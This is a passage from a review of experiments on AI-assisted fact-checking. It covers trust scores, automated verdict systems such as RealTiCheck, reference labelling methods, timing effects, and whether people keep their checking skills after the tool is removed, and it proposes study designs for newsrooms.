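Participants were very confident in their verdicts, averaging 6.35 out of 7. The researchers could compare 79 verdicts on the planted claims with their own labels. Participants were right on 42 of 45 verdicts about accurate claims but only 15 of 29 about misleading ones. Most of the mistakes involved a claim that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories, which was based on the true statistic that dramas have the highest average ratings. The automatic verdicts were right in only 12 of the same 29 cases, yet participants rated that feature 5.59 out of 7 for helpfulness, level with the chart tool and above the other two.

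The study had no unassisted arm, so it doesn't show that FYI made people less accurate. Those 29 verdicts might have been worse without the tool. The study can't show a time saving either. Participants took 24 minutes on average to reach about six verdicts, but they had to explain their thinking aloud, and the researchers had told them they weren't being judged on speed or correctness.

Thinking aloud may also have changed the ratings. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to judge meals while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the version with photographs, the opposite of the result when people worked silently. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. People using FYI alone might check less thoroughly and like different features.

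### Equal trust for different reasons

Even a sound trust score may not show why people trust a tool. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 291 American adults, led by researchers at Penn State. Participants saw six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact-checks attributed to either an AI or human checkers. The fact-checks cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording or gave no reason.

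People trusted the AI and the human checkers about equally. With roughly 145 people for each, the study could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, so any gap was probably modest. Some people saw machines as more objective and precise than humans, which raised their trust in the AI, while others saw machines as lacking human judgement, which lowered it. McVerry (2026) reports for the university in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that these two views cancelled each other out. Participants trusted AI more to spot warning signs in the text and humans more to piece together evidence.

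Evidence-based fact-checks were easier to understand than those based on wording, but they made people more likely to think that the AI lacked human judgement. Better understanding therefore doesn't always bring more trust. A newsroom with only the average scores couldn't tell whether readers doubted the AI's precision or its judgement, and these problems need different solutions. The participants were reading finished fact-checks, so their trust is weak evidence of how someone would use the AI to check a claim.

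### Why trust is still worth measuring

The time a tool saves a newsroom depends partly on how often fact-checkers use it, and Altoe and colleagues regard trust as one of the strongest psychological influences on whether journalists adopt automated fact-checking. Suppose one tool saves four minutes per claim, but fact-checkers distrust it and use it for only 10% of their claims. It saves an average of 24 seconds across all claims. A second tool that saves one minute per claim but is used for 60% of claims saves an average of 36 seconds. An experiment that requires everyone to use the tool would rank the first one higher, even though the second saves that newsroom more time.

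Some evidence suggests that trust scores predict use. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI, describes a 12-item trust scale that other researchers validated for current AI systems, along with a three-item version. Scores on both changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. Stated intentions are weaker evidence of use than a record of what people do at work over several months.

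Trust in an AI tool can be only weakly linked to behaviour. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a conversational AI and then looked at people's decisions after talking to it. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and that trust mattered less than people's prior opinions.

People may also rely on a tool they distrust because they have no alternative, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI bad at mathematics but used it anyway, and one said that nothing else was available at two in the morning. A fact-checker on a deadline could do the same, and so be exposed to the tool's errors despite giving it a low trust score.

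Measuring both trust and performance lets researchers find useful mismatches between them. High trust in a tool that makes people less accurate suggests that they need clearer warnings or better access to sources. If people distrust a tool that helps them, this suggests that they haven't seen enough evidence of its reliability, or that it fails in ways the experiment did not test. Researchers can learn more by asking about trust several times, including after the tool has made a visible mistake. One FYI participant stopped using the automatic verdicts for the rest of the session after a single wrong answer. Researchers could not have traced this change to its cause with only a questionnaire at the end.

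## Professional fact-checkers and claims less than a day old

Most of the journalists who rated AI tools did not check any claims themselves. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) instead hired seven professional fact-checkers to check 174 claims over six days, and compared their verdicts with those of an automated system, RealTiCheck.

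Every claim was less than 24 hours old. Most tests use older claims, whose answers may already be online. For example, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that chatbots could do worse on breaking news, where information is incomplete or changing.

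### How RealTiCheck reaches a verdict

RealTiCheck combines web search with language models and works in four steps:

1. It searches the web for news coverage related to the claim.
2. It filters the results, keeping only mainstream news, only relevant documents, or only documents that pass both tests.
3. A language model judges whether each remaining document supports the claim.
4. The system compares the share of supporting documents with a threshold. If the share is high enough, the verdict is that the evidence supports the claim.

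Arya and colleagues tested the filters on benchmark claims using macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts and gives each type of verdict equal weight. Keeping only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, keeping only relevant documents by 14.7%, and doing both by 19.1%. The news filter may help less with new claims, because in the first hours the only source may be a local website or an official's own statement, and fact-checkers prefer primary sources anyway.

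Combining the documents by majority vote often did worse than using a threshold, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that many documents don't address the claim. Suppose a search finds eight articles about a factory fire. Three confirm that a nearby school has closed, and the other five were published before it closed. A majority vote would find the claim unsupported, while a 25% threshold would accept it. But two careless reports out of eight would also be enough to meet that threshold.

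Those two reports might have the same origin, since news sites often reprint agency copy. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that counts evidence from a common origin only once and accepts a contradiction only when two of its readers agree. The first rule would matter most early in a story, when many outlets copy from one source.

RealTiCheck's two possible verdicts are also coarser than a fact-checker's. "Does not support" can mean that reporting contradicts the claim or that nobody has confirmed it yet. A newsroom might publish "false" in the first case, but in the second it would have to wait or say that it didn't know.

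### How well the system matched the professionals

The professionals judged the claims on the evidence available at the time. They did not always agree, and Arya and colleagues report a separate score for claims with unanimous verdicts. The professionals also worked quickly. If two people judged each claim and all seven worked every day, each person gave about eight verdicts a day, whereas a published fact-check can take hours or days. Their verdicts were therefore probably closer to a first assessment than to a finished fact-check with expert interviews and an editor's approval.

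The main scores concern claims that the evidence supports. Precision is the share of the system's "supported" verdicts that match the professionals'. Recall is the share of the claims the professionals found supported that the system also found supported. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a 75% threshold, precision was 0.88, so about one in eight of the system's "supported" verdicts conflicted with the professionals' verdict. With a 25% threshold, F1 was 0.83. Arya and colleagues suggest that newsrooms could use a setting that avoids false positives on ordinary days and switch to one that misses fewer supported claims during high-stakes events.

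Whether an F1 of 0.83 is good depends on the share of claims the professionals found supported. If that share was 70%, a program that answered "supported" every time would have scored 0.82. If it was half, the program would have scored 0.67. This F1 also leaves out correctly rejected claims, although rejecting claims is a large part of a fact-checker's work. The precision figure is uncertain too, because a strict threshold leaves fewer "supported" verdicts to calculate it from. If 44 of 50 such verdicts had matched, the 95% interval would run from about 76% to 94%.

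The system's F1 was 0.87 on claims with unanimous verdicts. At least one professional disagreed with the label on each of the other claims, so some of the system's apparent errors there may be errors in the labels. But unanimous claims are also likely to be easier for the system, so the higher score doesn't show how much of its disagreement with the labels came from labeling errors.

### What an assisted arm would add

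The professionals and the system worked in parallel, so these scores measure how often they agreed, not how much the system helped. A system that agrees with professionals on nine claims out of ten may save them no time if they have to repeat every search to find the one on which they disagree. A system that agrees less often might still save them an hour by finding the right document.

To measure how much RealTiCheck helps professionals, researchers would randomly assign them to check each claim with it or with their usual tools, and record how long they took. Both groups would have to start on a claim at about the same time, because someone who starts three hours later may find an official denial that did not exist earlier. RealTiCheck would also need to run its search then. A third group could see the documents it found without its verdict, since evidence alone worked best in the experiment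 at Google DeepMind.

A study of the same size would still be too small to settle the question. If two people per arm checked each of the 174 claims, each arm would have 348 verdicts. If about 80% of the verdicts were right, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about six percentage points, even before accounting for the verdicts coming from only seven people. The study could hardly rule out a three-point loss in accuracy.

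### Who decides which verdict is right?

Researchers can make that calculation only if they know which verdicts are right. For older claims, they often use a single published verdict, as Roitero and colleagues did with PolitiFact's ratings. That verdict has been through a full editorial process, but researchers can rarely compare it with a second one. Arya and colleagues cite research that found Snopes and PolitiFact overlapped on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022. A claim less than a day old usually has no published verdict.

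Another option is to have several people judge the claim and take a majority vote. *CAAFC* (2026), which describes an automated fact-checker, used the majority of three annotators as its reference label. These labels agreed almost perfectly with the unanimous labels of its language models (Cohen's kappa of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotators only had to choose the stronger of two pieces of evidence and then answer "true" or "false", and *CAAFC* notes that such simple labels tend to produce high agreement. Professionals who search for their own evidence and can answer "not enough evidence" have many more ways to disagree.

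Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a different rule for a benchmark of 1,913 claims from chatbot answers in Japanese. Three professional annotators judged each claim from the same set of web pages. If one judged the claim "supported" or "refuted" and the other two answered "not enough evidence", that one annotator's verdict stood. The majority vote applied only when annotators were split between "supported" and "refuted".

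The rule makes sense when the evidence is hard to find. Suppose three people check whether a company has recalled a toy, and only one finds the notice on the regulator's website. The other two haven't shown that there was no recall, but they would win a majority vote. But one person who misreads a page can also overrule two who were rightly cautious. Niwa and colleagues had two more annotators relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. However, the new annotators saw the passage behind the original judgement, so this tested how people read the evidence, not whether they would have found it.

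The choice of labelling method can change a result a great deal. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) used two automatic methods to judge whether the evidence supported 2,000 claims made by Reddit's AI search feature. One method flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both methods flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Financial claims had the highest rate with either method, so the ranking of topics was more reliable than the rates. Comparisons between an assisted arm and a control arm might be similarly robust, but only if labelling errors affect both arms equally.

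A comparison of assisted and unaided fact-checkers is biased against the tool if the unaided group supplies the reference labels. Suppose three unaided professionals judge each claim true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If their majority vote is the reference label, each of them will match it 84% of the time, because their own vote helped to decide it. An assisted professional who is just as accurate but has no vote will match it only 74% of the time, so the tool would appear to reduce accuracy by ten percentage points even though it had no effect.

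A separate panel avoids this problem. Its members should not know which arm a verdict came from, because someone who dislikes AI may judge assisted work more harshly. Researchers would remove any wording that reveals use of the tool and show the panel the sources that both arms found. The panel shouldn't use the tool either, or its labels may be biased towards the tool's answers. Such a panel is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for annotators who worked from pages selected in advance, and checking a new claim from scratch would probably cost much more.

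### How timing can change which arm looks better

Even a careful panel can only use the evidence that exists when it looks. It may correctly choose "not enough evidence" on Monday, when a minister's resignation is only a rumour, but that verdict would be wrong a week later if the government had confirmed the resignation. The problem extends beyond breaking news. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of the questions behind their benchmark had answers that could change, so they attached a date to every label.

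In this example, which uses invented numbers, each arm checks the same 100 new claims. That day, a panel settles 70 of them and labels the other 30 "not enough evidence". A week later, it rescores those 30 and finds that 20 were true, 5 were false and 5 are still unresolved. The tool in the assisted arm tends to give a definite answer, so its users say "not enough evidence" less often.

| Correct verdicts | Control arm | Assisted arm |
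|---|---|---|
| 70 claims settled on the day | 56 | 56 |
| 30 open claims, same-day label | 24 | 12 |
| 30 open claims, label a week later | 8 | 17 |
| All 100 claims, same-day label | 80 | 68 |
| All 100 claims, label a week later | 64 | 73 |

The control arm is 12 points more accurate when its verdicts are scored against the same-day labels, and 9 points less accurate when the same verdicts are scored against the later ones. Fact-checkers score well on the same-day labels by staying within the evidence, whereas under the later labels any verdict that proved right counts as correct, including a lucky guess.

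The tool may have encouraged people to guess, or it may have found good evidence that the panel missed. The panel could find out which by checking the date of each source for the disputed claims. If the tool found a reliable confirmation that was already online, the same-day label was wrong and the researchers should correct it. If the confirmation came later, the assisted verdict was a guess, and a newsroom that publishes such guesses will eventually call a false claim true.

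Researchers could therefore report two results, one scored against what a checker could have known on the day and one against what turned out to be true. The first is a fairer test of the checker, but the second matters to readers, who may have acted on the verdict. Before they see the verdicts, the researchers should choose which result will decide whether the tool passes.

### Eighty-two photographs overnight

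In the experiments so far, a person reaches the verdict, with or without help. Some practitioners now let an AI agent do the whole check and read the result afterwards. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes running such an agent overnight on 82 new photographs from the social network X. He had tuned it on a couple of hundred examples, and says he draws on eight years of building automated fact-checkers.

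One photograph supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview suggesting that they met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game in the background, which did not go on sale in North America until June 2005. In another case, it traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph taken on a film set, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand and the car behind him were the same in both pictures.

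Caulfield calls the checks brilliant and predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process. The examples are impressive, and each links to sources that a reader can open. But this is a practitioner's report on his own tool, with examples he picked himself, and it has no control arm or count of errors. He writes that the agent "saves hours" but doesn't record how long he spent reviewing the checks. He also writes that the agent's work still needs human validation.

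The time saved also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Caulfield thought the Bieber picture was obviously AI-generated, and it carried SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-made images. His agent couldn't read the watermark, so it had to reason from the game's release date. On a couple of other pictures, Caulfield added a watermark check by hand, which took thirty seconds. For a picture like the Bieber one, the agent may have saved a fact-checker very little time in reaching a verdict, though it also wrote an explanation that could go into the published article. Most experiments leave out writing the explanation, so they would miss any time saved on it.

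### Measuring the review of a finished check

When the agent produces a finished check, a person decides whether to accept it. The human time required is the time to review the check plus the time to redo it if the reviewer rejects it. The agent's running time requires no human labour, but an overnight run is a long delay when a claim is already spreading.

The Bieber check links to five pages. If all 82 checks linked to that many and a reviewer spent a minute on each page, the review would take almost seven hours. Checking 82 photographs by hand could still take far longer.

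Accuracy depends on two kinds of decision: the errors a reviewer catches and the correct verdicts they wrongly overturn. If reviewers replace every error they catch with the right verdict, then:

change in accuracy = share of checks that are wrong × share of those caught − share that are right × share of those wrongly overturned

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors. Those corrections raise accuracy by three percentage points, but wrongly overturning just over 3% of the correct checks would cancel the gain. A reviewer's mistakes matter more as the agent becomes more accurate. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people overruled slightly more correct explanations than incorrect ones. Professionals might do better, but none of the studies so far has measured how well they review finished checks.

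A small trial can't measure well how often reviewers catch an agent's errors, because an accurate agent makes few of them. At 95% accuracy, a batch of 82 checks would contain about four errors. If a reviewer caught three of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Researchers would need a much larger batch, or they could plant checks they know are wrong. Planted errors should be as plausible as real ones and not much more common, since a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes will probably start reading more carefully. Recording the order of the checks would also help show whether reviewers miss more errors late in a long batch.

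A check can also reach the correct verdict but get a supporting fact wrong. If the agent had given the wrong release date for the Xbox game, the Bieber photograph would still be fake, but a newsroom that published the check would have to print a correction. Reviewers of finished checks therefore have to verify the supporting facts as well as the verdict, and a study should count the factual errors that remain in the text they approve.

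## What people can do after the tool is taken away

Someone who reviews an AI tool's finished checks has to be able to check claims without it. They also need that ability when the tool is down or a claim is too new for it to find anything. An experiment that stops after one assisted session can't show whether using the tool strengthens or weakens that ability, because participants don't work alone afterwards.

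Research on other tasks gives some reason to expect that people will do worse after an AI tool is taken away than if they had never used it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in high-school mathematics. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did better during practice than students who practised without AI, but worse afterwards, when the chatbot was removed. A version with more structured help largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated assistant for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. But they chose whether to ask, so weaker players may simply have asked more.

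A single-session study can also miss a benefit, because a tool that shows its working might teach people how to check claims over time. The paid raters at Google DeepMind seemed to improve over several rounds. Testing whether people have become better at checking requires new claims, because they may just remember the answers to the old ones.

### Ten days after using Althea

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, ran such a test with 961 American adults from an online panel. Their tool, Althea, looks up a source's record, finds published fact-checks, gathers evidence and sets out opposing arguments. The guided group chose among these functions and gave their own view after each one. The summary group saw a verdict and its evidence immediately. A self-search group checked the claims without Althea, and another group read unrelated news. About ten days later, the researchers invited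 everyone back to judge claims without the tool.

| Group | People | Accuracy in first session | Returned | Later accuracy, repeated claims | Later accuracy, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 203 | 83.5% | 74.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Summary | 218 | 84.0% | 70.6% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated news | 219 | 59.1% | 67.3% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Self-search | 321 | 73.2% | 45.8% | Not tested | 77.1% |

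In the first session, people who used either version of Althea scored about 25 points higher than those who read unrelated news. That advantage had disappeared ten days later, when they were tested on new claims. This is the study's most reliable comparison, because Churina and colleagues randomised the three groups at the same time and similar shares of each group stayed in the study.

The estimates are still not very precise. The published test statistics imply a standard error of about four points for each difference. Compared with the news group, the 95% interval runs from about 8 points lower to 7 points higher for the summary group, and from about 10 points lower to 5 points higher for the guided group. Neither form of AI help produced a detectable lasting benefit, but the study can't rule out a small benefit or a moderate harm.

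On repeated claims, both AI groups were still eight or nine points ahead of the news group, so people probably remembered some of the answers. Accuracy on these claims fell in all three groups. Among people who returned, it fell by nearly 28 points in the summary group and by 9 points in the news group. The news group had received no AI help, so losing the AI probably doesn't explain all of the summary group's fall.

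The guided version was also closer to the summary than its description suggests. Its fact-checking function could supply a verdict, although Churina and colleagues present the tool as withholding one. In a conversation they print, about whether Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson, it returned the rating "True" from Snopes. Participants in both groups could therefore copy a professional fact-checker's answer, which may be why their scores were so close. Participants who used more of the tool's functions were no more accurate ten days later. The median session lasted only 14 minutes, so even a good teaching tool would have had little time to work.

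### Does AI help prevent people from learning?

Churina and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the self-search group, which scored at least 15 points higher on the new claims than any other group. They conclude that the help that most improves accuracy while people have it is the least likely to teach them to check claims for themselves.

The evidence for this trade-off is weak because the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase and did not randomise it with the others. Its members resembled the other participants in age, gender, education and politics, but they may have differed in skill or motivation. They also judged only five new claims in the follow-up quiz, while everyone else judged five new and five old ones.

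Dropout makes the comparison harder still, because only 147 of the 321 self-searchers returned. Those who returned had scored 75.8% in the first session, compared with 71.0% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. To see how much dropout might matter, Churina and colleagues removed roughly the top third of the returning self-searchers' scores. The group's average fell to between 63% and 67%, which was still higher than the other groups' averages, but no longer significantly so.

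The more usual check removes people from the group that kept more of its members, here the news group, on the assumption that the extra people who returned were its weakest. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that this would raise the news group's average to about 77% and close the gap, but the assumption is extreme. The researchers also calculated that the missing self-searchers would have had to average between 43% and 48% on the new claims to erase their group's advantage. That seems unlikely given their 71% in the first session, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

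Some self-searchers may also have looked up the answers again. In the first session, the researchers told them to use any websites or tools they normally would, which could have included a chatbot. The follow-up was meant to be unaided, but people took it online, and nobody recorded which sources this group consulted. The returners' accuracy barely changed between sessions, from 75.8% to 77.1%, which would be consistent with working the same way both times. If they did search again, the study would be comparing people who searched with people who answered from memory.

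Practising without AI may well teach people more. Churina and colleagues cite research showing that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. To test this for fact-checking, researchers need to assign people at random to the self-search group as well as the others, and give everyone the same quiz.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, randomised all their groups together. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore judged genuine photographs, some with false captions. One group talked to a chatbot that questioned them step by step before giving its verdict. This group's ability to tell true from false improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, more than that of people given links or a written explanation. When the group was tested without help a week later,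 it no longer had an advantage.

The chatbot group also declined relative to the control group, most sharply in India and Singapore. Some of that decline could be the group losing its early advantage. In India, however, the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed, which Jaidka and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of harm. That is a reason to test for harm elsewhere, but the finding needs to be replicated because it appeared in only one of three countries.

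### A month of conversations with a chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, over three sessions two weeks apart. The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. Each item paired a headline with an image, and half the items were fabricated. The analysis covers 67 people, because 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 who failed attention checks.

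Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 points. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes. Their accuracy on the real items stayed about the same, whereas it should have risen if they had simply become more likely to answer "real".

The decline looks like an erosion of skill, but no group did the same tasks for four weeks without AI, a limitation Rani and colleagues acknowledge. If such a group had declined just as much, the chatbot would not be the cause. Participants may have grown bored by their third visit. The researchers divided 49 items among the sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot. The unaided test also came at the end of a session of about 40 minutes, when people may have been tired.

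Scores from the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, are a better guide to lasting skill. They fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent or tired during a session and partly recovered before the next one. But the two declines differ by only 8.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 6, so the difference itself is uncertain.

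Participants' own impressions were not a reliable measure of what they had learned. Eighteen of the 67 began sceptical and came to believe that the AI was teaching them, but the group's unaided accuracy did not improve.

### Measuring what remains

Trattner proposes two measures for experiments of this kind:

epistemic transfer effect = later accuracy after practice with the AI − later accuracy after another activity

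tool-removal cost = accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it, both measured soon after practice

Measuring the epistemic transfer effect requires testing everyone on new claims, without the AI or anything equivalent, after a delay of perhaps one or two weeks. To measure the tool-removal cost, researchers randomly decide which claims a person checks with the tool. Despite its name, the tool-removal cost measures only how much the tool helps at that moment, so a large value does not mean that anyone has lost a skill.

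The transfer effect depends on the activity chosen for comparison. In Trattner's example, people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after doing something unrelated. The effect of practising with AI is therefore zero compared with practising alone, but 10 points compared with the unrelated activity. For Althea, the randomised estimates are −0.6 points for the summary and −2.7 points for guided use, both compared with unrelated news. There is no sound estimate for either compared with practising alone.

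In Trattner's study of 552 American adults, participants judged four claims with the assistant and then four without it. When the assistant gave its answer first, accuracy was 88.6% with it and 69.2% without it. When it showed evidence first, accuracy was 92.1% with it and 64.3% without it. Because the assisted claims always came before the unassisted ones, tiredness could account for part of each gap. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned to judge 16 new claims. Those who had seen evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, but the results were too uncertain to show that the two designs were equivalent within five points.

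In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) suggests why accurate help might teach so little. The theory assumes that people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves, even incorrect ones, provided they then receive a correct explanation. When an assistant always seems right, they have less reason to examine the evidence. An assistant known to make mistakes could therefore teach them more, as could a task they can't complete by copying the assistant's verdict. So far Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, which show what follows from its assumptions but not whether people learn this way.

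The theory's main outcome is delayed unaided judgment, measured months after practice on topics people have not practised. They can accept a claim, reject it or withhold judgment. For example, a trial in trained athletes can't settle whether a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, so the right response is to withhold judgment. Trattner scores the test by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of contradicted claims rejected + share of unsettled claims left open) ÷ 3

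Someone who rejects every claim scores one third, however many false claims the test contains. This matters because a tool could leave people more suspicious without making them better at judging evidence. Separate scores for the three kinds of claim would show whether people had become better judges or only more suspicious.

Trattner estimates that it would take about 530 people per group to show that two groups are equivalent within two points on a test of 18 claims.

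### What happens to people who already have the skill

The experiments with the public test whether a little help teaches people to check claims. Professional fact-checkers already know how, so they have less to learn from a tool, and they could lose skills if it takes over the work that keeps them in practice. None of these experiments measures that loss, and Trattner states that the theory does not cover skills people already have.

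Daily work may help professionals keep their ability to check claims unaided, but only if they still do enough of the checking themselves. A fact-checker who uses AI for one claim in ten gets plenty of unaided practice, much more than one who spends the day approving the AI's finished checks, even if they have the same job title and use the same tool.

The closest evidence on experienced practitioners comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors' unaided performance changed after exposure to AI. That study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies performed without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the patients or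 the season may have contributed to the drop. Like the month-long chatbot study, it had no group that continued without AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the medical evidence contested and treats aviation as the better-established example. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If fact-checking is similar, professionals might search as well as ever but become slower to notice that a source is missing or that they should call an expert.

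Some loss of skill may be acceptable. Trattner points out that a calculator can be valuable without teaching arithmetic. Newsroom staff don't need to be able to do by hand everything that software does reliably, as long as they can recognise when the software is wrong.

### A follow-up test for a newsroom

A newsroom could measure any loss when it introduces a new tool. It would give the tool to a randomly chosen half of its fact-checkers immediately and ask the others to wait three months. Those waiting would be a control group, working on the same news over the same period. Few organisations still use no AI at all, so the control group would probably keep its existing tools. The result would show the effect of adding the new tool, not the effect of AI in general.

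Participants would take one unaided test before the three months and another afterwards. The claims should be new to them and have no published verdicts. Researchers would prepare two sets of claims and reverse their order for half of each arm, so that a harder second set wouldn't be mistaken for a loss of skill.

For the test, the newsroom would switch off the new tool, chatbots and AI summaries in search results. Participants would keep ordinary search, databases and the telephone, since professionals don't check claims from memory. Browser records would help show whether participants had followed the rules. The test would take place at the start of a working day, so that researchers wouldn't mistake tiredness after hours of assisted work for a loss of skill.

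A separate panel would set the reference labels. The test should include claims that the available evidence can't settle. Researchers should record time as well as accuracy, because a fact-checker who is out of practice may still reach the right verdict but take twice as long. After the unaided test, researchers could measure how much the tool helps participants by having them check a few more claims, with the tool available for a random half.

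One newsroom would rarely have enough fact-checkers for this test. If 60 fact-checkers each checked 20 claims with about 80% accuracy, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the groups would be about five percentage points, assuming modest differences in skill. Such a study would fail to detect a true six-point loss in accuracy more than a third of the time. Several newsrooms would therefore need to run the same test, randomly assigning fact-checkers within each newsroom.

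Researchers should report how many people they assigned to each arm, how many took the second test, why the others didn't, and how those others had scored at the start. Anyone who stops using the tool should still take the test and be counted in the arm they were assigned to. Suppose 24 of 30 people in the assisted arm return and average 82%. If the six who are missing would have averaged 60%, the average for the whole arm would be 77.6%. Researchers can't know those six scores, but they can report how low the scores would have to be to change the conclusion.

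## What the studies have in common and where they differ

Eight studies provide most of the evidence on how AI tools affect fact-checking, and no two compared the same things. In the last column of the table, "confidence" means that the researchers asked people how sure they felt about their own verdicts, not how much they trusted the tool.

| Study | Participants | Claims | Tool | Control arm | Time | Accuracy | Conditional accuracy | Trust |
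|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 113 and 109 crowdworkers | 5 | Predictions about headlines; sliders to correct them | Headlines alone; predictions without sliders | No | Yes | Partly | Confidence |
| Fan and colleagues | Crowdworkers and graduate students | 500 | Question-and-answer briefs | Search bar | Yes | Yes | No | Confidence |
| Si and colleagues | 80 crowdworkers | 200, based on Wikipedia | Passages, explanations or both | Claim only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Confidence |
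| Schmitt and colleagues | 406 crowdworkers, 27 journalists | 8 news items | Simulated verdicts, some with explanations | None; own earlier verdict | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Roitero and colleagues | 200 crowdworkers | 120 from PolitiFact | Summaries | Full web pages | Yes | Yes | No | Self-reported reliance |
| Jain and colleagues | Crowdworkers | 1,918 chatbot sentences | Different parts of an AI assistant's output | Own web research | Charted, not analysed | Yes | Yes | Inferred from accuracy |
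| Arya and colleagues | 7 professional fact-checkers | 174, under a day old | Automated verdicts | None; nobody used the tool | No | System only | No | No |
| Churina and colleagues | 961 American adults | Public claims, with a test ten days later | Guided checking or summaries | Own search; unrelated news | Session length | Yes | No | Confidence |

Only the study by Fan and colleagues analysed time per claim and also let the control arm search for evidence, as fact-checkers do. Schmitt and colleagues gave participants a full trust questionnaire but reported no times. Two of the eight studies included professionals, but neither timed them both with and without a tool, so every figure for time saved comes from people who don't check facts for a living.

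### Why the time saved ranges from 13% to 60%

Summaries saved 13% of the time per claim in the experiment by Roitero and colleagues, while explanations saved 60% in the one by Si and colleagues. The starting times were similar, 142 seconds with full web pages and 152 seconds with retrieved passages, so the summaries saved 19 seconds and the explanations 91. Percentages are misleading when the starting times differ. The briefs in Fan and colleagues' experiment saved only about 20%, but the starting time was 8.8 minutes, so they saved nearly two minutes per claim, more than the explanations did.

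The time a tool saves depends largely on which step it replaces. Halving a step that takes up a quarter of the job saves 12.5% of the total time, and even eliminating it would save only 25%. Summaries shorten only the reading, while explanations also replace much of the work of deciding whether a claim is true. People in the explanation experiment had little else to do, so explanations could shorten most of their task.

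A tool also saves no time on text that people would have skipped anyway. The ten passages in Si and colleagues' experiment totalled about 1,880 words and would take roughly eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Participants spent two and a half minutes on the whole task, so they must have skimmed or skipped most of the text. In the summary experiment, most people opened one page per claim. A professional who reads every source in full has more reading time to save, but also more reason to open the originals whatever the tool provides.

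Showing people a verdict saves time only if they don't go on to read the evidence. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the saving disappeared when people had the passages as well as the explanation. Fact-checkers who insist on opening the sources are in a similar position, so the 60% figure probably overstates the time a newsroom would save.

Time savings can vary even with a single tool. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an assistant for people who review court cases that may be decided without the defendant taking part. In 204 paired comparisons, the assistant cut reviewing time by over 25% and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The time saving was between 24% and 34% for most of the legal requirements, but was not statistically significant for two, including whether the defendant had agreed to the debt.

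### Control arms that use AI

ChatGPT did not exist when Fan and colleagues published their experiment in 2020, so keeping chatbots out of a control arm was simple. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above their links, so someone told to use "ordinary search" may still read that answer first. Churina and colleagues cite surveys in which half of American adults use a chatbot and a quarter use one daily, most commonly to search for information. Participants in their self-search group could use whatever tools they normally used.

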